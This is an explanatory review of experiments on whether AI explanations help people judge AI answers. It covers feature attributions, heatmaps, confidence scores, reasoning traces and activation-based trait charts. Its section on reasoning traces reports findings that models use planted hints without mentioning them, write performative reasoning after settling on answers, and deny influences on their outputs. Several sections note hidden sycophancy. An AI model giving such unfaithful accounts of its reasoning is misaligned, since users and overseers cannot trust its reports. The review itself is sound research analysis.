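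The +30 for income is easy to misread too. It is an average, since income added either 20 points or 40. It also doesn't mean that a higher income would have raised the score further, because it describes the effect of this applicant's actual income. Attributions don't show whether the prediction is right, either. The same two bars could appear for an applicant who repays the loan and for one who defaults.

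### What people read into an explanation

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. Their 200 participants were from the United Kingdom, and about four in five knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw explanations of a model that used health measurements such as glucose and body mass index to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease.

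Each person saw four explanations: a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall, a plot of how the prediction would change with two of the measurements, a sentence describing a change that would have led to a low-risk result, and the model itself. The researchers chose models simple enough to explain exactly, so unfaithful explanations could not have caused any misreadings.

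For each explanation, participants marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Only one of the two could be judged from the explanation. With the bar chart, 68% were right about a statement that could be judged from it, such as which measurement mattered most. But the chart showed only how much each measurement mattered, not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk. Many participants still answered "true" or "false". "Cannot infer" was the right response to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average.

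The easier explanations misled more people. Participants found the bar chart and the plot easier to understand than the other two explanations, and they were more accurate when judging statements that these two could confirm or refute. But they most often recognised the limits of one of the harder explanations, a sentence about a low-risk result, and only 39% did so. People who misread the bar chart were also more confident in their answer than those who recognised its limits.

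Some of these answers may have come from general knowledge rather than a misreading of the chart, since most people have heard that a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. SHAP bars would also have prevented this mistake, because they show the direction of each feature's effect on the case. However, Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people made the opposite mistake and drew general conclusions about a model from attributions for single cases.

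In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, the model had classified every case correctly, so the results can't show whether misreadings stop people from catching errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had tested that earlier, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Across a series of experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some people saw the features and their weights, while others saw the same predictions without the weights.

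Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the weights of a model with few features were better at working out what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and they were no better, and sometimes worse, at noticing its large mistakes. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, and people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them. This is discouraging for attributions, because a short list of exact weights is simpler and more complete than anything LIME or SHAP can provide for a complex model.

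### Heatmaps and similar examples

An image-recognition network computes maps of where it detects various patterns in a picture. Grad-CAM, a common way of making heatmaps for images, weights each map by how strongly its pattern raises the score of the predicted category, adds the maps together and lays the result over the picture. The heatmap shows where the important patterns are but doesn't identify them. If it highlights the cap of a mushroom, the user still doesn't know whether the colour, the shape or the texture mattered.

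In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) asked 501 people to imagine gathering mushrooms for a stew with help from an app that identified species from photographs. The photographs showed species that people can confuse with others, and some of the app's identifications were wrong. One group saw no explanations, and a second saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. A third saw similar examples, which were the photographs that the model's internal calculations placed closest to the new one. The last group saw concept labels, which named the patterns that most influenced the identification and showed where they were in the photograph.

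Showing people similar examples improved their decisions the most. Humer and colleagues conclude that established methods such as Grad-CAM may be less useful to ordinary users than expected.

The researchers already had reason to suspect this. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, their account of the whole project, describes two earlier experiments in which the app showed heatmaps and similar photographs together. People made more correct decisions with this combination, both in a group of 410 online and among 328 visitors to an art festival. But most of the festival visitors who saw explanations said they had mainly looked at the similar photographs, and many seemed to find the heatmaps hard to use. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have given heatmaps part of the credit for an improvement that probably came mostly from the photographs.

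Similar examples may work better because people can use them to check the answer itself. Someone can compare a photograph of the species the app named with the mushroom in front of them, without knowing how the model works. With a heatmap, they have to judge whether the model used the right parts of the image, which is hard if they don't know which parts of a mushroom distinguish an edible species from a poisonous one.

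### Attributions compared with confidence scores

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, tested several types of explanation with 288 people judging loan applications, most of whom had little experience of the task. After a practice round, each person accepted or rejected eight applications. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: SHAP bars, similar past applications, an if-then rule, or examples of changes that would have reversed the recommendation.

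People who saw SHAP bars were not significantly more accurate than the other groups (p = 0.035, against a threshold of 0.01 to account for the number of hypotheses tested). The examples of changes showed more promise than the SHAP bars, although people found them harder to understand. A follow-up analysis suggested that the examples raised accuracy, mainly on applications the AI got wrong, but the evidence for that difference also fell short of the threshold.

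The AI's confidence had a much clearer effect. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people would follow a recommendation. Averaging the published results for the eight applications gives the following rates:

| Share of people who followed the AI | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 88% (two applications) | 57% (three applications) |
| AI was wrong | 79% (two applications) | 72% (one application) |

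Following the confidence score was a poor strategy in this study because the AI was right on two of the four applications where its confidence was high and three of the four where it was low. Cau and Spano chose this mix deliberately. They told participants that the AI was 83% accurate, although it was right on only five of the eight applications. On average, people accepted 69% of the correct recommendations and overruled 23% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 52%, barely better than chance and worse than the 62.5% they would have scored by following the AI every time.

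Cau and Spano calculated the confidence scores from a measure of the model's uncertainty, and the low scores ranged from 9% to 43%. These can't have been ordinary probabilities, because in a yes-or-no decision, a 9% chance of being right would mean the other answer had a 91% chance. The experiment shows that a confidence score can influence people strongly even when it doesn't help them.

Cau and Spano (2025) compared confidence and explanations across two tasks in a second paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*. When the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8. Attributions for the individual case multiplied the odds by about 1.5, compared with a rule or a general summary of the model. A correct decision in these cases meant following the AI, so neither figure shows that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

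This second paper does not independently confirm the first, because it reanalyses data from 146 participants in the same loan experiment. It also reanalyses data from 96 participants in an earlier experiment in which people screened job applicants. Cau and Spano report that no type of explanation significantly reduced over-reliance in that hiring experiment.

### People who enjoy effortful thinking

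Attributions take effort to interpret, so they might mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." In the loan experiment, Cau and Spano split participants at the median score. Among those who saw explanations, high scorers were no more accurate than low scorers and did not find the task easier. The hiring experiment also found no difference in accuracy or over-reliance.

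When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, the combined analysis did find that the type of explanation mattered. People with a low need for cognition copied the wrong answer less often when they saw attributions for the individual case instead of a rule or general summary, but people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard, copied it more often. Cau and Spano suggest that this second group may have used the attributions to persuade themselves to accept the AI's answer.

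This finding is fragile. It comes from 133 decisions and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). The paper's figures also conflict. In the text, attributions reduced copying from about 28% to 11% among people with a low need for cognition and raised it from 17% to about 24% among the others. The coefficients in the paper's table imply much higher rates for the hiring task, falling from 81% to 62% in the first group and rising from 67% to 80% in the second. Both versions show the same pattern, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The two original experiments found no difference, which is better evidence and gives designers little reason to show attributions only to people with certain personalities.

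### When the reason is obviously irrelevant

Defenders of attributions can reply that most of these experiments did not test them fairly. An attribution can expose an error only if it shows a reason that the user recognises as bad. If the model based its decision on income and debt and still got it wrong, the attribution will look sensible, and no user could spot the error from it.

In their paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues showed that highlighting the basis for a model's predictions can help people spot a flawed model. They deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. They then showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students. Ten of the students trusted the model at first. After LIME highlighted the snow as the reason for the predictions, only three did. However,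 all the students had studied machine learning and would have known that models can learn from the background of a picture.

The mushroom experiment provides some evidence that this also works for non-specialists. The researchers sorted the explanations in advance into those that looked reassuring and those that raised doubts, such as a heatmap that highlighted the background instead of the mushroom. Explanations seemed to help most when they raised doubts about a wrong answer or supported a right one. Similar examples raised doubts about a wrong identification for only two mushrooms, and people who saw the examples made far more correct decisions about those two.

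The other experiments rarely met this condition, if at all. Xuan and colleagues used no wrong predictions. The loan experiment included three, but Cau and Spano selected applications by the AI's correctness, confidence and recommendation, not by whether the attributions looked odd. In the apartment experiments, the number of bathrooms was a good reason for a higher price, but the model gave it too much weight for an unusual apartment. These results suggest that attributions help little with the many errors that have plausible reasons, though they may still help when the model's reason is absurd.

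An attribution can also look odd when the answer is right. The more accurate the tool, the more often an odd attribution will be a false alarm. Suppose a loan officer uses a tool that gets 90 of 100 recommendations right, and its attributions look odd for half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. The officer would see 14 odd attributions, five for wrong answers and nine for right ones. Reversing all 14 recommendations would reduce the number of correct decisions from 90 to 86. The officer would do better to treat an odd attribution as a reason to check the application by other means, which could catch five of the tool's ten mistakes.

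## Does reading a language model's reasoning make trust in it better founded?

A loan officer needs some skill to read a chart of attributions, but anyone can read a paragraph explaining why an application should be rejected. Written reasoning can also include steps the officer can check, such as a sum or a claim about the bank's rules. However, a language model can justify a bad decision as fluently as a good one.

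Users may see a raw reasoning trace, a summary of a trace, or a rationale that the model writes after its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries, while DeepSeek R1 shows its raw trace. A summary leaves out most of the trace's text, so it can lose information even if the trace was faithful.

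### Is the text faithful?

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when the relevant information passes from the question into the reasoning and then into the answer, and as unfaithful when that information goes straight from the question to the answer.

Researchers often look for this shortcut by adding a hint to the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models frequently based their answer on the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Planted hints are artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that also found unfaithful reasoning in questions without hints. For example, a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", which suggests that its written arguments did not decide the answers.

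The order of the text can mislead too. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the traces of nine open-weight models with measurements of their internal computation. The models had often settled on an answer well before it appeared in the trace, while the text continued as if the question were still open.

Reasoning traces affect a model's answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into the traces of three reasoning models, across 45,000 samples, and found that the insertions reliably changed the answers. When the researchers asked the models about this influence, the models generally did not acknowledge it. A user who asks a chatbot why it gave an answer receives the same kind of after-the-fact account, which may also leave out what influenced the answer.

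*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. So a trace is probably more informative about a long calculation than about a judgement the model could have made without writing anything down.

Even an unfaithful text could help users if it contained an argument they could check or a mistake they could see. Finding out whether people use it that way requires experiments on people.

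### Judging answers to exam problems

Palod and colleagues wanted people to have to depend on the explanation, so they recruited high school graduates, who knew some science but not enough to solve most problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong, and earned a $0.25 bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

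There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, one also saw the raw trace, and one saw a summary of the trace. The fourth group saw a one-sided rationale, in which another model argued that the answer was correct. The last group saw arguments both for and against the answer.

The main measure was false trust, the share of the answers people judged correct that were in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

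| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided rationales persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers. They report that only the display of arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

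The paper's own figures don't support this claim well. False trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than that group and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. They judged correctly 60.4% of the time, as did people who saw arguments for and against, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. People who saw the summary also judged both right and wrong answers better than the answer-only group.

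The one-sided rationale fits the paper's conclusion better, because people who saw it accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. False trust was still lower than when people saw the answer alone, because acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones. A designer who looked only at false trust could therefore miss that people were accepting more mistakes.

The experiment is too small to rank the five displays. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The 7-point gap between the group shown only the answer and the group shown arguments for and against it has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The true margin is probably wider because each person made four of those judgements. People shown the trace accepted about 15 points more of the right answers, which is slightly larger than the margin of error, but this is one of many possible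 comparisons. The safest conclusion is that no display came close to solving the problem, since people in every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

The best display also depends on how accurate the tool is. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with arguments for and against. People who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time.

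In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided rationale helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But the AI had produced the trace on the way to its answer, whereas a different model had written the rationale afterwards.

People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67%, against 56%). Confusing traces seem to have accompanied wrong answers more often, so a confusing trace may be a useful warning.

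A larger experiment had less favourable results for reasoning traces. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten problems in the style of the US law school admission test with help from an AI. Summaries of the reasoning raised trust but did not change performance. People shown full traces from an open-weight model did worse than those shown only the answer. People in every group greatly overestimated how well they had done.

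### Arguing against the answer

Showing people arguments for and against an answer remains promising, although a study of 25 people is too small to establish that it works. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people over-relied on an AI less when they saw reasons it might be wrong than when they saw ordinary explanations supporting its answer.

People might also reject good answers. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Ratings shifted when people read a language model's arguments for the answer, against it, or both. People probably knew these subjects well already, so an argument against a correct answer might sway them even more on a technical question.

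Much depends on whether the argument identifies a real fault. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer lists mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but doesn't show that the AI made any of them. A reader who couldn't solve the integral would learn little from this list, because it could appear beside almost any answer to the problem.

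### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

Professionals often have information that the tool lacks. A loan officer might know from an interview that an applicant is about to start a better-paid job. Reading the AI's reasoning could make it easier for the officer to notice that it doesn't account for the new job.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 752 people played hiring managers. For each candidate, participants decided alone whether to hire, saw a language model's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Some saw no reasoning, some saw one line of argument, and others saw three that led to the same recommendation.

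For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the other ratings in the formula that set the correct decisions. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
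|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra human information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Once participants had the extra rating, they agreed with the AI less often and their decisions became much more accurate. Both changes were smaller among those who saw reasoning. One line of argument had about the same effect on agreement as three.

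Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out human knowledge. The increase in agreement is good evidence that the reasoning influenced people who had a reason to be sceptical, since they had already made their own decision. The smaller gain in accuracy is harder to interpret because it is the difference between the two halves of the experiment, and reasoning also modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was usually wise. People who saw the reasoning may therefore have gained less partly because they were already more accurate in the first half. The hiring task was also artificial, and an experienced manager might be less willing to set aside private knowledge.

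### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

Reading a model's reasoning should be most useful when the reasoning contains a visible mistake. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, but inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong ones.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had planted mistakes in the rest: a missing important step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

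| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust followed the quality of the reasoning here, mostly when the text contained a visible error. People who noticed an error in flawed reasoning rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it rated theirs at 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning. Noticing the error may have lowered people's trust, but those who already disagreed with the AI's verdict may also have looked harder for errors.

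Missing steps are a serious weakness because they are common. When Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models without planting any errors, omissions were the most frequent fault, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts. Some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state, which isn't always inattention.

The researchers also varied the wording, making some versions hedged ("might", "perhaps") and others confident ("definitely", "clearly"). Agreement and trust barely changed, but people reported errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These rates are too low to come from the flawed texts alone, so they appear to include texts without errors, where any report was a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports, although the drop was clearest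 for missing steps.

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that an explicit statement of confidence did affect trust. Its 68 participants saw answers to factual questions, with rationales that were either sound or flawed. Some rationales ended with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", and others with an expression of doubt. Participants accepted 96% of the answers with the confident ending and 84% of those with the doubtful one, although the ending was unrelated to whether the rationale was sound. Each participant saw every kind of ending, which may have made the contrast more noticeable than the scattered changes of wording in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

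Flawed rationales lowered acceptance of the AI's answers from 94% to 86%. Because a flawed rationale can accompany a right answer, this drop may not reflect good judgement. In one example, the AI correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast, although its rationale began by placing the city in California. A reader who rejected the answer because of the rationale would have been wrong.

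More forceful arguments did not help people either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, and three-quarters also read its explanations, which were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

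The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but reliance tapered off when the explanations became extremely persuasive. Those explanations also slowed people's decisions. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. This would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not improve the results.

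### Does the layout help?

A clearer layout might make mistakes easier to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting reasoning from GPT-5. Fifty people recruited through announcements in university classes looked for planted errors in some of the texts. On a separate problem, they rated how much they would rely on each format.

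| Format | Preferred overall | Sound reasoning wrongly flagged | Planted errors located | Stated reliance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
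| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

The largest group preferred a plan followed by a solution, but people located far more errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. In this case, they also said they would rely most on the format that best helped them find errors.

The differences in false alarms are weak evidence because they rest on so few judgements. With 50 people who each judged a format once, 19.2% must mean 5 false alarms in 26 judgements, and 7.7% of 26 would be 2. The difference in locating errors is much larger, but everyone saw all six versions of the same problem, some with a planted error and some without. They could have found a mistake by remembering that an earlier version gave a different figure, which a user who sees only one version can't do.

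## What happens when users see a language model's internal activations?

A language model computes every word it writes from its internal activations, so these may show what led to an answer even when the model's written reasoning leaves it out. However, users can only read someone's interpretation of the activations, which may be wrong.

Few researchers have shown a model's internal activations to non-specialists. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) mapped the existing interfaces to model internals and found that most serve expert auditors. The main evidence on other users comes from two experiments at the MIT Media Lab. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn showed people a chart of a chatbot's personality traits before they talked to it. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User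 Calibration* (2026), the same researchers tested a chart that changed during the conversation.

### From activations to a trait score

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Traits such as warmth often correspond to directions in these numbers, so the activations shift one way when the model writes warm replies and the opposite way when it writes cold ones.

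The 2026 experiment found the direction for empathy in four steps, and the 2025 experiment used nearly the same method:

1. A language model wrote five pairs of instructions for the chatbot. One of each pair asked for compassion, and the other asked for detachment, with a focus on facts alone.
2. The chatbot answered 40 questions under each of the ten instructions, such as how to support a friend who had just lost a job. This produced 400 replies.
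3. Another language model rated the replies, and the researchers discarded those that didn't show the intended trait.
4. The researchers averaged the activations for the empathetic replies, did the same for the unempathetic ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is the trait direction, v.

They could then score any new activation, a:

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

The numerator is the sum of each number in a times the matching number in v, and the denominator is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v. A positive score counts as empathetic and a negative one as unempathetic.

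Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 1) for empathetic replies and (−2, −3) for unempathetic ones. Then v is (3, 4), and ‖v‖² = 9 + 16 = 25. A new activation of (−1, 0) scores (−3 + 0) / 25 = −0.12, or slightly unempathetic.

In the 2026 experiment, the researchers took the activation from the last token of the user's message, so the score was ready before the chatbot began its reply. To check the scores, they had a language model write instructions for ten levels of each trait. The intended level accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the scores for each of the six traits (R² ≥ 0.90). This is good evidence that the scores reflect how the chatbot was instructed. Three people also checked a sample of the instructions, but nobody compared the scores with human ratings of the chatbot's replies.

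Participants saw the scores as a circular chart. Its inner ring was green for desirable traits, red for potentially harmful ones and grey for neutral ones. Wedges extended from the ring, with longer wedges for stronger traits. Opposites such as "empathetic" and "unempathetic" had separate wedges. Hovering over a wedge showed a short description and a percentage.

### Trust in a chatbot people designed themselves

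In the 2025 experiment, 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support, then chatted with it for ten minutes. They could go back and revise the instructions. Before chatting, 42 saw a chart of the traits their instructions would produce, while the rest saw only a list of definitions.

Some of the readings were weak. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for five of the eight traits, but about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Participants saw a percentage for hallucination, as they did for the better readings.

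After the chat, people who had seen the chart rated their trust at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = .042, d = 0.46). This fits the small average link between explanations and reported trust. However, the chart group had already been somewhat more trusting before the chart appeared. Trust then rose slightly more in that group than in the other, but the difference was not significant (p = .437), so the chart may have added little.

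The chart also made no measurable difference to what people did. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 versions of their instructions on average, compared with 1.58 in the other group. The two groups' chatbots had similar traits, so any extra trust did not come from having a better chatbot. People who saw the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, yet they rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

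Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy because most reasonable instructions produce an acceptable support chatbot. One participant's comment suggests that a chart could help in harder cases. The participant had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that it had low priority, and then received false information from the chatbot. But the readings for honesty and truthfulness were among the least reliable.

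### A chart that changes during the conversation

The 2026 experiment had 246 participants and used a larger chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B. This time, the researchers wrote two sets of instructions, one for a helpful assistant and one for a bold character willing to play any role. Everyone first chatted with one of these chatbots without a chart. In a second session with the other chatbot, 81 people again had no chart, 85 had a fixed chart based on the instructions alone, and 80 had a chart that updated after every message. The updating chart also plotted how a trait had changed over the conversation and labeled the largest change "Behavioral Swing."

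After ten minutes of chat, participants rated the chatbot on each of the six traits. Karny and colleagues compared these ratings with the chatbot's average scores over the conversation, with both on a scale from −1 to 1:

error = √(average over the six traits of (rating − score)²)

In the first session, when nobody had a chart, the average error was 0.64 for the assistant and 0.69 for the role-playing character. In the second session, people with either kind of chart had a lower error than those without (d = −0.36), mainly when they talked to the role-playing character. The updating chart reduced error more than the fixed one (d = −0.32, p = .037). This second result is less certain because it disappeared when the researchers compared ratings with the chatbot's first or last scores instead of the average. They argue that the average best fits the task, but they did not preregister their hypotheses.

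Trust rose by 0.27 points on a 7-point scale among people who never saw a chart (p = .014), but not among people who saw one. People without a chart also became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour.

The two experiments seem to have found different effects on trust, possibly because their designs differed. In the 2025 experiment, participants saw a chart of a chatbot they had built to be supportive, so a large green section could have reassured them that their instructions had worked. Participants in the 2026 experiment watched someone else's chatbot and were told to pay attention to how its personality changed. Labels marking a "swing" may have made that chatbot seem less predictable. But the labels can't fully explain the difference, because trust didn't rise among participants who saw the fixed chart either.

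The two studies may also not disagree. The 2025 experiment found no significant difference in how much trust changed. The 2026 paper reports that trust rose in one group and not in the others, without testing whether the changes differed between groups. Both results are consistent with the chart having little or no effect on trust.

Karny and colleagues interpret the 2026 result more favourably. They suggest that the charts restrained overconfidence, since people who saw no chart became more trusting and confident but no more accurate. This interpretation depends on whether the experiment measured accuracy properly.

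### Accuracy measured against the chart's own scores

Karny and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's ratings by comparing them with the same scores the chart displayed. People who remembered the chart would have counted as more accurate even if those scores had been random numbers.

The researchers reply that participants could not simply read the answer off the chart, because they had to judge the whole conversation and not a single turn. This makes copying harder, but people with the updating chart could still look at a trait's score for every turn so far and estimate the average by eye, so the measure isn't independent of the chart. Copying would also explain why the updating chart did better than the fixed one, since it showed more of the scores that counted. The experiment does show that people without technical training can read such a chart and use it in their ratings, which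 wasn't certain beforehand.

Another result raises doubts about the scores. In the first session, people's ratings were further from the scores after the chat than before it, with the average error rising from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. Karny and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's replies don't reveal its underlying behaviour, but the scores may also measure something other than the behaviour people saw.

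One participant, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. P224 could see the updating chart but preferred to judge the text, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. But the chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues count P224's rating as the largest possible error on the trait, although they accept that the replies seemed supportive on the surface.

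P224 probably judged the replies correctly. The empathy direction came from contrasting compassion with a focus on facts, so practical advice may score as unempathetic even when it is kind. Two other participants' conversations fit this explanation, because their scores were negative during questions about retirement savings or national politics. By contrast, when the researchers simulated messages meant to draw out unempathetic replies, the score fell by an average of only 0.12 for the assistant and 0.06 for the role-playing character. Messages meant to draw out empathy raised it by 0.66 and 0.69, respectively.

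Zero may also be the wrong dividing line. In the two-number example above, the new activation scored −0.12 and so counted as unempathetic. But the same formula gives the average empathetic reply a score of 0.28 and the average unempathetic reply −0.72, so the new activation's score is closer to the empathetic average. Zero is halfway between the averages only if both are the same distance from the origin, and Karny and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. Their R² test wouldn't detect the problem, because it checks whether scores rise with a trait, not where they cross zero.

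The score could be useful because it might pick up something the text hides. Karny and colleagues chose activations partly because they might show flattery that isn't obvious in the model's reply. That is a good reason to measure sycophancy this way, but a weaker reason to measure empathy, since what matters to the user there is mostly in the reply. An unempathetic reading could still be a useful warning if cold replies followed, but the paper doesn't report that they did in this conversation.

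In another case, a participant's judgement matched scores they never saw. Their fixed chart showed slight empathy, but they found the assistant "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The later scores averaged −0.51 after the conversation turned to personal finance. The researchers picked both this case and the others because the participants' ratings were unusually close to the scores or far from them, so these cases can't show how often the scores are right.

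A third participant expected an empathetic assistant, watched the chart swing with each question, and then rated the assistant unempathetic. This person counted among the most accurate in the experiment. But if the score was wrong about practical conversations, the participant relied too much on an explanation, and the experiment cannot distinguish that from an accurate judgment.

### Readings that users can check

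TalkTuner, a dashboard built at Harvard in 2024, shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them, such as their age. Users can check that inference because they know their own age, but they can't look up how empathetic a chatbot is. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, traces the idea for the dashboard to a conversation in Portuguese between ChatGPT and the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas. When she asked what to wear to a work event, the chatbot recommended a suit and addressed her as a man.

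Yida Chen explains in *Demo of our TalkTuner system* that the researchers trained simple classifiers to infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from LLaMa2Chat's activations. A dashboard displays each guess with a confidence score and updates it as the conversation continues. Users can change a guess and see how the model's answers change.

Nineteen people tried it, and after six turns of conversation, the guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Weaver describes the participants as students, so "adult" was probably an easy guess for age.

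Participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its guesses about them. The dashboard also helped them notice stereotyped behaviour, such as less detailed answers for women than for men, which often reduced their trust, with good reason. Accurate guesses are a weaker reason for trust, because a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly can still give that person bad advice. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the dashboard itself changed anyone's trust.

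Weaver reports that participants at a 2025 workshop on the project worried that some readings reflect stereotypes more than insight and that malicious actors could misuse dashboards. Karny and colleagues also warn that a company using their chart could display less sycophancy than it measured, which might lead users to think the chatbot's answers were more factual than they were.

### Watching an answer form

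PatchLens, a tool from Northeastern University, lets users test whether an activation affects the model's answer. It adapts two research techniques for people without a background in AI (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). One, the logit lens, converts the activations at each layer into the words they are closest to. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the closest word to the activation at "Tower" in one middle layer is "France", and "Paris" is third.

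The second technique, activation patching, copies an activation from one prompt into another. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If a user drags the activation from "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt to the matching place in the Colosseum prompt, the answer changes to "Paris". This is evidence that the model uses that activation to produce the answer. Users could not run such a test with the MIT charts, but a single patch tests only one place in one pair of prompts.

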